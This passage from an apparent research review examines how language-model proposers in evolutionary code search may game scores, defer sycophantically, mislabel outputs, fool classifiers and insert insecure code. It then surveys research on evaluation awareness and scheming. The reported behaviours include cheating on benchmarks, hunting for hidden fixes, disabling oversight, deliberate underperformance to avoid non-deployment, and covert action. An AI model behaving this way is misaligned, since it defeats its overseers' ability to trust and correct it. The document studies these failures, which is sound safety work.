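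Chance is the only available explanation for GenProg's empty lists, and it is enough to explain the missing slice. The sumcheck branch fits better with the model having recognized the benchmark, which it named in its explanation. Naming the benchmark openly is evidence against concealment but not against intent, since a model can knowingly take a shortcut and say so. None of the cases above requires intent to explain it, but their designs couldn't have ruled intent out.

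The explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if researchers changed the search:

| Change to the search | Chance variation | Recognition | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model with random edits | Simple exploits still appear | Exploits that need knowledge of the test disappear | Same as for recognition |
| Hide the score formula and the scored settings | No change | Fewer exploits | Fewer exploits |
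| Say that unscored settings matter just as much | Little change | Fewer exploits | Exploits may continue |
| Ask the model whether its program meets the user's aim | It may not notice the flaw | It may defend the program as what the user asked for | It can identify the flaw, but may hide it |

The last two rows matter most for separating recognition from intent, but their results would be hard to interpret. A clear instruction would stop a model that had misunderstood the task, but it would also stop one that cheats knowingly only when it thinks the user doesn't mind. GPT-5's response to the strict wording in ImpossibleBench fits either explanation. Asking the model about its program is similarly inconclusive, because it might recognise a flaw on rereading the code that it had missed while writing it. The evidence of intent would be stronger if a model kept writing an exploit after a clear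 instruction, correctly identified the same exploit in someone else's program, and left it out when explaining its own program.

Random edits would also be a poor control for the kernel tasks, because few would produce code that runs. A fairer test would keep the language model and vary its prompt. Researchers could give one copy of the model the full prompt and another only the program and a request for a faster version, with the same evaluator and selection rule for both. If both copies wrote the same number of branches for the scored settings, the scoring information in the full prompt would not be the cause.

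Existing data could separate the model's contribution from that of selection. Gallego released every proposal from the kernel searches, including the rejected ones. Anyone could take the proposals whose parent had no branch for a scored setting and compare how often one was added among all of them and among those the loop kept. If 20% of all these proposals added a branch and 25% of the kept ones did, selection would have multiplied the odds by only 1.3, and most of the specialisation would come from the model. If the figures were 2% and 25%, selection would have multiplied the odds by about 16.

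## Does sycophancy matter when a score judges the work?

Findings about sycophancy may still apply to evolutionary search, because the proposer reads a prompt that people wrote, and in some searches a second language model does part of the judging. Unlike reward hacking, though, sycophancy needs someone to please, and an evaluator that only runs a program and measures the result can't be flattered.

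### What the experiments found

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the early research on sycophancy. In 2023, Perez and colleagues tested models with automatically generated questions and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer. Sharma and colleagues then studied five assistants, checking whether they matched their answers to the user's views, gave in to the user on matters of fact, or copied the user's mistakes.

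Researchers now measure several kinds of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes between abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, mirroring a user's opinions, and protecting a user's self-image. A model's result on one kind may be a poor guide to its result on another. *PARROT*'s (2025) review of earlier benchmarks reports correlations below 0.3 between the tests in one of them. Newer models have not clearly improved. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested was sycophantic on average, with no significant trend since 2024.

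Most of these tests are conversations. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, came closer to the work of a proposer. They took six existing benchmarks and added a confident but wrong suggestion to each task, such as a claim that the bug was in a particular file. The task and its tests stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five models solved on the three programming and terminal benchmarks, first without the suggestion and then with it:

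| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 → 76 | 71 → 60 | 68 → 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81 → 64 | 58 → 48 | 77 → 58 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80 → 71 | 62 → 63 | 67 → 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 → 71 | 54 → 43 | 69 → 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77 → 69 | 54 → 37 | 67 → 36 |

When Wu and colleagues added an instruction that named the false suggestion, most of the loss disappeared, so the suggestion probably caused it. These losses may be larger than an ordinary user's mistakes would cause, because a language model that had seen the correct solution wrote the benchmarks' suggestions.

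### Deference or imitation?

A model may follow a bad suggestion because it defers to whoever made it, or because it imitates whatever the prompt contains, regardless of the source. Either would narrow the range of what a proposer writes, but only deference is sycophancy, and it should weaken when the prompt no longer contains anyone to defer to.

Wu and colleagues used a language model to classify the moments in XYEval's reasoning records when agents followed the wrong suggestion. In 54–89% of these moments, depending on the model tested, the agent accepted the suggestion as fact without evaluating it. In only 2–10% did the agent explicitly appeal to the user's authority. Agents sometimes presented the suggestion as their own idea. A model can defer without mentioning it, so these figures may understate deference. But if agents follow wrong suggestions mostly because they accept them uncritically,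 a mistaken comment in a parent program could mislead a proposer even when no user appears in the prompt.

Another part of the effect is social. In simulated customer service, three Gemini models usually identified the problem in their private reasoning, but in 23–34% of those cases they never disclosed it to the customer. A search has no equivalent of this omission if its evaluator scores only the program.

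A direct test would be to give a proposer the same parent program under different descriptions, such as an expert's favourite approach or a randomly chosen attempt. If the proposals stayed closer to the parent when it was described as the expert's, deference would explain the difference. If they stayed equally close under both descriptions, imitation would be the better explanation, as it may be when models return to familiar programs without any selection.

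### Wrong instructions and a reliable test

Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five code models 538 faulty Python programs, with instructions that confidently blamed the wrong part of the code. The three open-source models did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. Yet when the team asked the same models whether the instructions identified the real cause, they overwhelmingly said no. As Jaiswal and colleagues describe it, this check used only wrong instructions, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have scored just as well.

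The team then repeated the repair for up to five passes, with a new wrong instruction and a failing test in each prompt. The models did not become more likely to resist the instructions as the failures accumulated. This resembles an evolutionary run without selection, because each pass started from the damaged program the previous pass had produced. The experiment included only problems on which following the first instruction had made more tests fail. A search that selected programs by the number of tests passed would have rejected those first edits and returned to the parent.

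When Wu and colleagues told agents always to follow the misleading suggestion, the agents still solved 50–61% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks by using test results to correct themselves. A mutation operator can't run tests before it responds, but the search loop does something similar by discarding proposals that fail.

Selection can't recover proposals that the model never wrote because it deferred to a mistaken hint. Suppose a model finds a certain improvement in 1% of its proposals when it considers the whole problem. If it follows the hint in 90% of its proposals, and the hinted approach can't contain the improvement, the rate falls to 0.1%. With 150 samples, the chance of finding the improvement drops from 78% to 14%. With a million samples, the model would almost certainly find it either way.

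Some behaviour that is a fault in an assistant is harmless in a mutation operator. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes over-compliance in coding agents, which keep modifying code when no change is warranted, and calls it the coding analogue of sycophancy. A mutation operator is supposed to propose another change every time, and if the change is worse, the search wastes one model call and one evaluation.

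### Hints and starting programs in real searches

Hints have helped some searches and hindered others. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports that, on a transaction scheduling problem, hints about batching led the search towards worse designs. Without the hints, OpenEvolve found a 30% faster policy. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) repeats this example and adds one in which a hint helped. For the problem of sending data to several destinations, suggesting a shared tree of routes led to a program that scored 48% higher.

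The evaluator doesn't use hints, so any effect they have must come through the proposer. The effect of the starting program is harder to attribute. On a scheduling problem called Can't-Be-Late, evolution from a simple greedy program gave better results than evolution from a stronger published policy. Either imitation by the model or selection could explain this. If most small changes to a strong program make it worse, the search rejects them and stays at that program, regardless of any bias the model has toward it. But a strong starting program isn't always a handicap. On a database task, the search began with a published method and made it three times faster in about 100 iterations.

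AlphaEvolve also responds to advice. Georgiev and colleagues found that insightful expert advice almost always led to significantly better results. They also observed that the system tried to get the most out of the advice "while retaining the gist of the original". This is useful when the advice is right, but it would keep the search close to a bad idea when the advice is wrong.

In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a target rather than a method. The task was to find a small set of points in a finite plane of *q*² points, such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. When told that a set of size *q*² − *q*^(3/2) + O(*q* log *q*) was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a multiple of *q*^(3/2) points, and it eventually reached the stated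 size. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the hint raised the number of points left out from 94,000 to about a million. The hint was true, and there was no matching run with a false target. The result shows that one sentence can redirect the proposer, but it is not evidence of sycophancy, since a mathematician would also search differently after learning what was achievable.

### False labels in ACES

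When a language model does some of the judging, the proposer's text can influence the judge directly. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) presents one example, ACES, a system that evolves Python puzzles instead of solutions. Each puzzle is a short test program, and an answer is correct if the test returns True.

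ACES is designed to generate difficult and varied puzzles. It measures difficulty by having a model attempt each puzzle 50 times, and discards puzzles the model never solves. For variety, a labelling model tags each puzzle with the skills it requires, from a list of 20 such as recursion or geometry. Puzzles with the same combination of skills share a cell in an archive. In each round, ACES picks a target combination at random, takes example puzzles from the three nearest occupied cells, and prompts a generator model for new puzzles that need the target skills.

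In preliminary experiments, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in their descriptions, even though solving them didn't require those skills. The labelling model assigned the claimed skills, so the puzzles entered rare cells. ACES then used them too often as examples for later prompts, which spread the misleading descriptions further. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), who retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, add that the archive in this test began with only three puzzles. Most cells filled up, so the system appeared to be producing varied puzzles.

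The generator and the loop both contributed. The model produced the first false descriptions by claiming to have delivered the skills named in the prompt. This fits the definition of sycophancy fairly well, because the text matched the request but was inaccurate. It could also be a failed attempt to follow the instructions, if the model wrote the right description and then couldn't write a puzzle to match. Dharna and colleagues describe the generator as lying to find a shortcut, but neither account shows that it knew another model would read its descriptions.

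The archive then amplified the error. Suppose one cell holds 100 correctly labelled puzzles and another holds a single mislabelled one. If ACES draws examples from both cells equally often, the mislabelled puzzle appears in prompts 100 times as often as the average correctly labelled one. Measuring difficulty by actual attempts gave little protection, because difficulty only affected which puzzle ACES chose within a cell, and when a cell held one puzzle, ACES chose it whatever its difficulty.

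Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model write each description separately, without seeing the target skills. Even so, on 60 puzzles that the researchers labelled themselves, only 71% of the model's labels were correct, and the model found only 75% of the skills it should have. But ACES also produced more varied puzzles than the main alternatives on measures of variety that the search never used, so false labels probably don't explain its final results.

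Other studies suggest that the labelling model's mistake was not unusual. *Your Wish Is My Commit* cites research in which models grading code followed instructions hidden in the submissions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on problems accompanied by a wrong answer and a plausible, model-written justification. Some of the strongest models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable to being misled. In a search, a program's comments could act as such a justification.

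### A fooled evaluator in Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses evolution to find prompts that make a target model give unsafe answers, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. A mutator model rewrites an earlier prompt to fit a new category, such as fraud disguised with misspellings. The target answers the new prompt, and an evaluator decides whether the prompt replaces the current best one in that category. To stop the mutator from copying, the system rejects prompts that are too similar to their parents.

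The first version scored each prompt by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search began to fool this classifier as well as the target. The mutated prompts were so unusual that the classifier labeled safe answers unsafe, and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work.

Selection can produce this outcome without any sycophancy from the mutator. Suppose 0.1% of proposals are real attacks, and the classifier flags all of them, plus 1% of the safe answers. Among 10,000 proposals, it would flag ten real attacks and about 100 harmless ones, so about 91% of the flagged prompts would be mistakes. Later rounds would build on those mistakes. The mutator's habits affect how often such prompts arise, but the team did not compare mutators, so the size of that effect is unknown.

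Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the score with a judge, a language model that compares two answers and picks the less safe one. The judge votes several times, with the answers in both orders. The researchers compared this search with one that used the score of a classifier called Llama Guard. The score-based search did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which neither search had used for selection. It also nearly stopped updating its archive once prompts reached the maximum score of 1, while a comparison has no maximum. The two searches used different evaluating models as well as different methods, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement under GPT-4 came from comparing answers instead of scoring them.

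The judge was also less exposed to the mutator's text than the labelling model in ACES was to the generator's. The team told the judge to ignore the attack prompts and compare only the target's answers, so a claim by the mutator that its prompt was effective could affect the verdict only if the target repeated that claim.

### Judges from the same model family

Llama 3 70B wrote, solved, described and labelled the puzzles in the main ACES experiments, and Llama 2 70B was both mutator and judge in Rainbow Teaming. Using one model in several roles raises the possibility of self-preference, in which a judge rates output from its own model family above equally good output from other families.

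A constant preference of this kind would cancel out in a search with one proposer, because every candidate would get the same bonus. It would matter if several model families supplied proposals, if the search compared a model's program with one written by a person, or if the judge preferred a style that its family uses often. If that style made a program 1.2 times as likely to survive, and children inherited it, the style's share would rise from 50% to 75% over six rounds.

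Neither study varied the judge's family, so neither measured how large such a preference is. Rainbow Teaming does offer some evidence that the preference had little effect on the final archive. GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the main Llama experiments to be successful attacks, so a model from another company mostly agreed with the Llama judge.

### Does sycophancy matter in proportion to the judge's role?

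In these cases, sycophancy didn't consistently matter more when language models did more of the judging. The batching hint misdirected a search even though a program did all the scoring. In Rainbow Teaming, language models did all the judging, but sycophancy by the mutator had no obvious role. How much sycophancy matters also depends on whether the prompt contains opinions that the proposer could follow and whether the proposer's claims reach the judge.

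Even when those claims do reach the judge, their influence need not be proportional to its share. Suppose a search combines a measured score *M* with a judge's score *J*:

*S* = (1 − *w*)*M* + *wJ*,

where *w* is the judge's share. A flattering but false comment raises *J* by *d* and leaves *M* unchanged. A competing honest edit raises *M* by *g* and leaves *J* unchanged. The false comment wins when *wd* > (1 − *w*)*g*, or

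*w* > *g* / (*g* + *d*).

If *d* is 0.2 and honest edits early in a run raise the measured score by 0.1, the comment beats an honest edit only if the judge has more than a third of the weight. Late in the run, when honest edits gain only 0.005, a weight of 2.4% is enough. A judge with a minor role, such as grading the simplicity of programs in AlphaEvolve, could therefore matter most when progress has nearly stopped. Removing comments before the judge reads the code would block the most obvious false claims, but a proposer could still make false claims in function and variable names.

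## Which of the model's tendencies enter a program without changing its score?

A model's tendencies can most clearly reach the final program through traits that the search doesn't score, such as the content of comments if nothing in the search reads them. Selection discards programs that are slow or wrong, but not programs with an odd style or a security hole that no test covers. Unscored traits spread alongside edits that raise the score, and the model's edits largely determine how common they become.

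### Style and length

*Let the Barbarians In* compares GPT-5 with Gemini 3.0 on ten problems in computer systems, using three open-source frameworks. Each combination had three runs of 100 iterations. GPT-5's programs averaged 461 lines and Gemini's 289. GPT-5's were longer on all ten problems, by 7% to 133%. GPT-5 tended to write many separate functions and to handle unusual inputs, while Gemini used less abstraction.

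Program length can vary without changing the score, most clearly on the problem of placing language models on processors at low cost. All six combinations of model and framework had average scores between 26.16 and 26.26, but GPT-5's programs averaged 328 lines and Gemini's 186. On other problems, length and score are harder to separate. In a framework called GEPA, GPT-5 beat Gemini on the three problems that required several techniques at once, and it wrote three to four times as much code, some of which probably contributed to the score.

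The framework affected program length about as much as the model did. Across both models, OpenEvolve's programs averaged 262 lines and ShinkaEvolve's 458. A figure like 461 lines for a model therefore reflects both the model and the frameworks it ran in.

Extra code can also contain extra defects. On a network congestion problem, GPT-5's longer programs in ShinkaEvolve had memory errors, such as using data after deleting it, that Gemini's shorter programs did not have.

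Older models differed in style too. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) measured 26 features, such as size and depth of nesting, of code evolved with a framework called LLaMEA. Programs by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o fell into different regions of a plot, which the paper calls coding "fingerprints". But most evolutionary runs also had their own regions, whereas runs of independent sampling from GPT-4 Turbo partly overlapped. Some of a run's style therefore probably comes from the early program that its later ones descend from. The plot was also a type of two-dimensional projection that can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

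### Insecure code that passes its tests

Security weaknesses do more harm than an odd style, and ordinary tests often miss them. A login page can accept every correct password, reject every wrong one, and still store the passwords where an intruder could read them. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that 29.2% of the working programs written by four open-weight models failed a separate security test. An evaluator that checks only whether programs work would score those programs as highly as the secure ones.

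Wording unrelated to the task may change how often a model writes insecure code. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks under 121 versions of a one-sentence system prompt and ran each combination five times. The basic version said only that the model was a helpful assistant that generates code, while others added a customer or a place. A second language model graded the answers. With the basic prompt, 19% of the answers were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

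This comparison is weaker than it looks. Each version produced 250 answers, of which about 48 were vulnerable for one version and 68 for the other. If wording had no effect, chance would still produce a gap that large in roughly 3% of comparisons, so 120 comparisons with the basic sentence should yield a few. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suspects cherry-picking, because CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet in other settings. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement led to significantly less secure code, but without the figures it's hard to judge how large or consistent the effect was.

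CrowdStrike also didn't test whether the code worked. One of its examples wasn't valid PHP, the language it was supposed to be in, so a search would have rejected it. In an example more relevant to evolution, the model was given a prompt about Uyghurs and built a working website with a sign-up form and an administrators' panel, but anyone could open the panel without logging in. An evaluator that checked only whether the pages worked would have accepted it.

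A basic FunSearch prompt has no place for this kind of wording, but an AlphaEvolve user's description of the problem might mention who the code is for. Wording unrelated to politics could also matter. *The Language of Security* (2026) examines coding prompts by deleting one grammatical part at a time, and recommends treating phrasing as a way to control security.

### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

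Some models behave well in ordinary conversation and badly when a prompt resembles part of their training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned (further trained) models on answers containing insecure code that the user hadn't asked for. The models then misbehaved on unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common remedies remove it or only hide it.

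Diluting bad finetuning data, one remedy for misalignment, can fail when the model answers inside a code template. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat answers. They then asked it eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. Fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. When a system prompt told the model to write its answer inside a Python string, in a template containing the words "COMPLETE CODE HERE", 22.3% of the answers to the same questions were misaligned, although the template requested nothing harmful. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from at most 2.1% to 31.2%.

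The team had better results with another remedy, finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples. Under the Python template, only 0.41% of this model's answers were misaligned (about ten in 2,400), compared with none from the original model.

The difference between 0.4% and 22.3% means that we can't assume a clean result in chat will hold for code prompts. A mutation prompt, such as FunSearch's unfinished function, is more like the Python template than a chat question.

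The experiment doesn't show that released models misbehave as mutation operators, because Dubiński and colleagues deliberately put large amounts of insecure code into the training data and graded answers to questions rather than edits to programs. They also cite a more realistic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that learned to cheat on tests during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misaligned behaviour in chat, but up to 70% of the misaligned behaviour remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. A mutation prompt is neither a chat nor an agent's task, so it needs to be tested separately.

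Most of the misbehaviour in these experiments could hardly affect a program. Praise for Nazis, for example, would at worst appear as a comment in a scheduling function. The insecure code that the models learned to write is more likely to end up in a program. CrowdStrike suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause of its results with DeepSeek-R1, though it had no access to the model's training. To check a proposer for this problem, researchers could send it real mutation prompts and test the security of its proposals, without using the results to guide the search.

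### Have researchers followed such traits along a lineage?

Van Stein and colleagues followed program size along evolutionary lineages and found that programs in LLaMEA runs tended to grow, especially with GPT-4o. On two of three tasks, more complex programs scored better, so selection could explain the growth. On the third, planning routes between cities, more complex programs scored worse in one framework, and complexity had no strong relation to score in the other. Code still grew during the runs, which suggests the models' edits were responsible. The trend isn't inevitable, because *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) shows that prompts asking for more or less of a chosen feature can steer the structure of evolved code.

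The closest evidence on security comes from *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026), in which models made chains of ten successive edits to 24 small programs for jobs such as checking passwords or querying databases. In one version, GPT-5 Nano's edits were kept only if the program passed all its tests. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the last program in each chain with the first. In 22.9% of the chains, it found new weaknesses of a kind that automatic scanners tend to miss, compared with 12.5% when every edit was kept. If each version had 96 chains, as in the main experiment, these figures represent 22 chains and 12, and the difference could be due to chance. Even so, the results give no sign that the tests protected security.

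The chains had no competing candidates and no score to improve, so they mainly measure how the model's edits affect security when security plays no part in selection. The effect depends on the prompt. In an earlier set of chains with GPT-4o, the final program had more vulnerabilities than the first in 52.8% of chains prompted for new features, 38.2% of those prompted for speed, and 28.6% of those prompted for better security.

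Other studies disagree about whether asking for security is enough to make code secure. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) found that vulnerabilities accumulated over ten rounds, often even when the prompt asked for security, and that more complex code had more of them. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), models reviewed their own code for three rounds, and the share of secure programs rose by 6.0, then 1.7, then 1.0 percentage points. Mutation prompts usually ask for a higher score, so the chains prompted for speed are the better comparison.

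None of these experiments tracked security while programs were being selected for a score, and Dubiński and colleagues graded single answers rather than lineages. The 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded could show how length and style develop, but they cover mathematical and contest problems, which rarely involve passwords or untrusted input. A better test would select programs like those of Chen and colleagues for speed and check the security of every ancestor of the winner. Repeating the search with several models would show how much any decline in security depends on the model.

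### A 15-line function and a file of several hundred lines

There are three main reasons to think that unscored traits matter little: short functions have no room for them, size penalties and cleaning remove them, and people can read the code. All three are more convincing for a 15-line function, typical of FunSearch, than for a file of several hundred lines.

Longer programs have more room for flaws that no test detects. If each line had a 0.1% chance of introducing one, a 15-line function would contain such a flaw 1.5% of the time, a 289-line file 25% of the time, and a 461-line file 37% of the time. But the risk also depends on what the lines do. A function that ranks items for packing into bins never handles a password, whereas a function of the same length that creates encryption keys is insecure if one line uses predictable random numbers. The cryptography programs in Chen and colleagues'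 main experiment had only 30–60 lines, yet 6.2% of GPT-5 Nano's chains on them ended with more serious vulnerabilities than they began with. FunSearch's functions are relatively safe both because they are short and because they mostly do pure calculation. A model's stylistic habits can appear in even shorter programs, as when models kept rewriting tiny grid programs into the same few structures.

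A penalty on program size discourages useless additions, but it can also encourage the removal of safeguards. FunSearch already favours shorter programs within a cluster, and *Let the Barbarians In* recommends a penalty on lines of code to discourage hard-coded solutions. Suppose a search subtracts 0.001 from the score for each line. A five-line passage that leaks data lowers the score by 0.005, but so does a five-line check that rejects malicious input. If neither affects the tests, the search favours deleting both. Replacing a secure random number generator with a predictable one may not change the line count, in which case the penalty does not discourage it. In Chen and colleagues' chains, a request to simplify the code similarly led the model to delete a function that validated user input.

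Cleaning the finished program has the same weakness. A user could delete each line in turn and keep the deletion whenever the score stayed the same. This would remove leftover code, but also any safeguard that the tests don't exercise. It would take 15 evaluations for the short function and 461 for the long file. If each evaluation takes an hour, the long file would need about 19 days of computing.

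Reading the code is the best of the three defences. A person can check every line of a 15-line function. For longer programs, *Let the Barbarians In* reports that its researchers "readily understood the generated solutions" in all the case studies and identified their main ideas. But it is easier to understand how a 400-line scheduler works than to notice that a check has been removed. Automatic scanners can miss problems too. When Chen and colleagues rejected every edit that triggered a new scanner warning, the scanner found no chain with more serious vulnerabilities at the end, but Claude Opus 4.5 found hidden weaknesses in 20.8% of the chains.

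Reading the edits instead of the finished program would help, because a deleted safeguard is visible in an edit but leaves no trace in the final program. The winning programs in Pelleriti and colleagues' runs were typically only a few edits from their starting point, so there would be few to read. Chen and colleagues automated a similar comparison. Their full system listed the safeguards in each program, rejected edits that removed an essential one, and told the model why. Hidden weaknesses then appeared in only 2.1% of chains. Programs had to keep essential safeguards even though the score didn't measure them, but this method works only for properties that someone has thought to specify.

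## Can a model that sees only a program know its situation and act on a hidden aim?

A model that deletes a security check while speeding up a program may just write code that way. The deletion would count as scheming only if it served a hidden aim, and a model can't deliberately hide an aim from people if nothing suggests to it that people exist.

### Three things a proposer might infer

A model might infer from a mutation prompt that its code will be scored, which inputs the evaluator uses, or what the search is for. A score or a version label is enough to tell it that its code will be scored, and knowing this does little harm because the user wants the model to aim for a high score. Knowing the inputs is more useful for cheating, since a model can tailor code only to inputs it knows or guesses. In Gallego's kernel searches, for example, two models named the benchmark in their reasons.

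Scheming depends on knowing who wants the program, where it will run, and whether the whole search is a safety test. A prompt with a circle-packing program, its score and a request for a better program would look the same whether it came from a mathematician, a student trying out an open-source framework, or a laboratory checking whether the model inserts flaws.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measures these inferences separately. Across 16 sets of prompts in five categories, it counts how often a model writes that it faces a test question and how often the model writes that someone intends to evaluate it.

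*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of ordinary use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. A model that guessed would have a 50% chance of scoring a random evaluation transcript higher than a random ordinary one. For the models tested, the chance ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6.

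GPT-5.4 was shown transcripts from two benchmarks, one of programming tasks and one of office work. It answered "evaluation" more than 89% of the time when asked where the transcript came from, but at most 5% of the time when asked about the motive behind it. So a model can recognise a benchmark task and still class its purpose as practical. Other models' answers differed less between the two questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "evaluation" at least 90% of the time on every question and benchmark.

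These figures describe what models can do when asked. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object in *Lessons from a Chimp* to calling this kind of ability awareness. They point out that a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that can't spot an evaluation when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. The bound holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

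### How thin can the cues be?

Small models seem to judge whether a prompt is a test mostly by its format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six open models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their answers. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking content made up over 90% of the stated reasons. In the largest models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, while the share citing memories of known benchmarks or reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%.

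Stated reasons can be inaccurate, so the team also measured which words in the prompt influenced the answer in two of the models. In the smaller one, 5% of the words and symbols accounted for about 70% of the effect, compared with about 45% in the larger one, so a few symbols can evidently be enough to sway the answer. But a model that classes anything with rigid formatting as a test would class nearly every mutation prompt as one, so its answer would not indicate who was running the search.

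A stronger model could infer more about its situation from what it remembers from training. The problem of packing 26 circles appears in several papers and code repositories about evolutionary search, so a recent model might recognise it without any scores or labels in the prompt. It could then guess what kind of system it was part of, but not who was using it or why.

Models don't always mention such guesses. In earlier work summarised by Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in one set of scheming tests, while models that answered without first reasoning mentioned it less than 1% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open models it examined distinguish evaluation from ordinary use somewhere in their internal activity, whatever they write. Many searches switch off the proposer's reasoning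 or discard its explanations, so the absence of such guesses from the recorded output is little evidence that the model made none.

### Models that recognised a benchmark and kept cheating

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that a model that suspects a test doesn't always behave better. Gui gave eight models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux, and ran each task three times. The models could read files and run read-only commands. Gui had blocked the network and removed every later version of the code from the project's history, so the models couldn't find the finished fix. Nearly every model looked for it anyway, mostly on the harder tasks.

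In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on a timing bug in Linux. It noticed that its copy of the code came from a temporary directory, reasoned that benchmarks are often built by copying a project from an earlier date, and concluded that the real fix might still be stored nearby. It searched the project's history, tried the network and then searched the rest of the disk, so recognising the benchmark guided its search without restraining it. When these attempts failed, it planned its own fix.

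Gui writes that "some models" behaved like this, but he does not say how many, and he did not compare this with a version of the same task that looked like ordinary work. His definition of cheating is also broad, since it includes some cases of listing installed software, which a programmer might do for honest reasons. Claude Opus 4.8, his baseline, met the definition on only one task, a build failure, where he considers the behaviour legitimate.

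A mutation operator has no tools, so it can't search a disk or a network. It could still reproduce a solution from memory, which Gui counts as honest work. The part of his finding that bears on evolutionary search is that the model inferred from one directory name, fairly accurately, how someone had built the task.

### Does suspicion of a test make tests of a proposer useless?

Evaluation awareness worries safety researchers mainly because a model might behave well only when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *p* when it has no such suspicion and never misbehaves when it does. If it suspects a test in a fraction *s*ₜ of test prompts and *s*ᵣ of real ones, then

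measured rate = *p*(1 − *s*ₜ), real rate = *p*(1 − *s*ᵣ).

With *p* at 1%, *s*ₜ at 80% and *s*ᵣ at 30%, a test would find a rate of 0.2% when the real rate was 0.7%. If suspicion is equally common in testing and real use, the test finds the real rate, however suspicious the model is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) makes the same point about agents, arguing that suspicion caused by the task itself doesn't bias a test if real use involves the same tasks. A test can also overestimate the rate, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would in real use.

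For a mutation operator, testers can record the prompts from a real search, send the same prompts to the model again, and inspect the replies. A frozen model with the same prompt and settings has the same distribution of replies whether or not anyone is testing it. Matching a test to real use is much harder with an agent, which can explore its surroundings and find signs that they are artificial.

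Replaying prompts has two limits. First, detecting rare misbehaviour takes many samples. If *n* independent replies contain no misbehaviour, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean replies would rule out rates above about 0.1% at that confidence level. Second, testers have to recognise misbehaviour, and they will overlook the same flaws in the test that they overlook in the search.

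### What have experiments on scheming found?

Most experiments on scheming give a model an aim, an obstacle, and the means to act. In 2024, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave models goals such as making public transport more efficient and told them to achieve these goals at all costs. The models then came across evidence that their developers wanted something else. According to Summerfield and colleagues, models sometimes took an unethical action, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, to reach their goal. In another of Apollo's tests, a model with the goal of advancing mathematics did worse on a set of questions when the researchers added to its instructions that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of them right.

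The stated goal seems to matter most. Ruan and colleagues, who found that rates of scheming rose steeply when an agent had a long-term goal, also tested pressure, such as a warning that failure would end the agent's contract. Pressure without a goal raised the rates by only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. Telling agents that people monitored their actions but not their reasoning was meant to lower the rates, but it raised them by about five points in three models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some agents acted covertly without any trace of a plan in their written reasoning.

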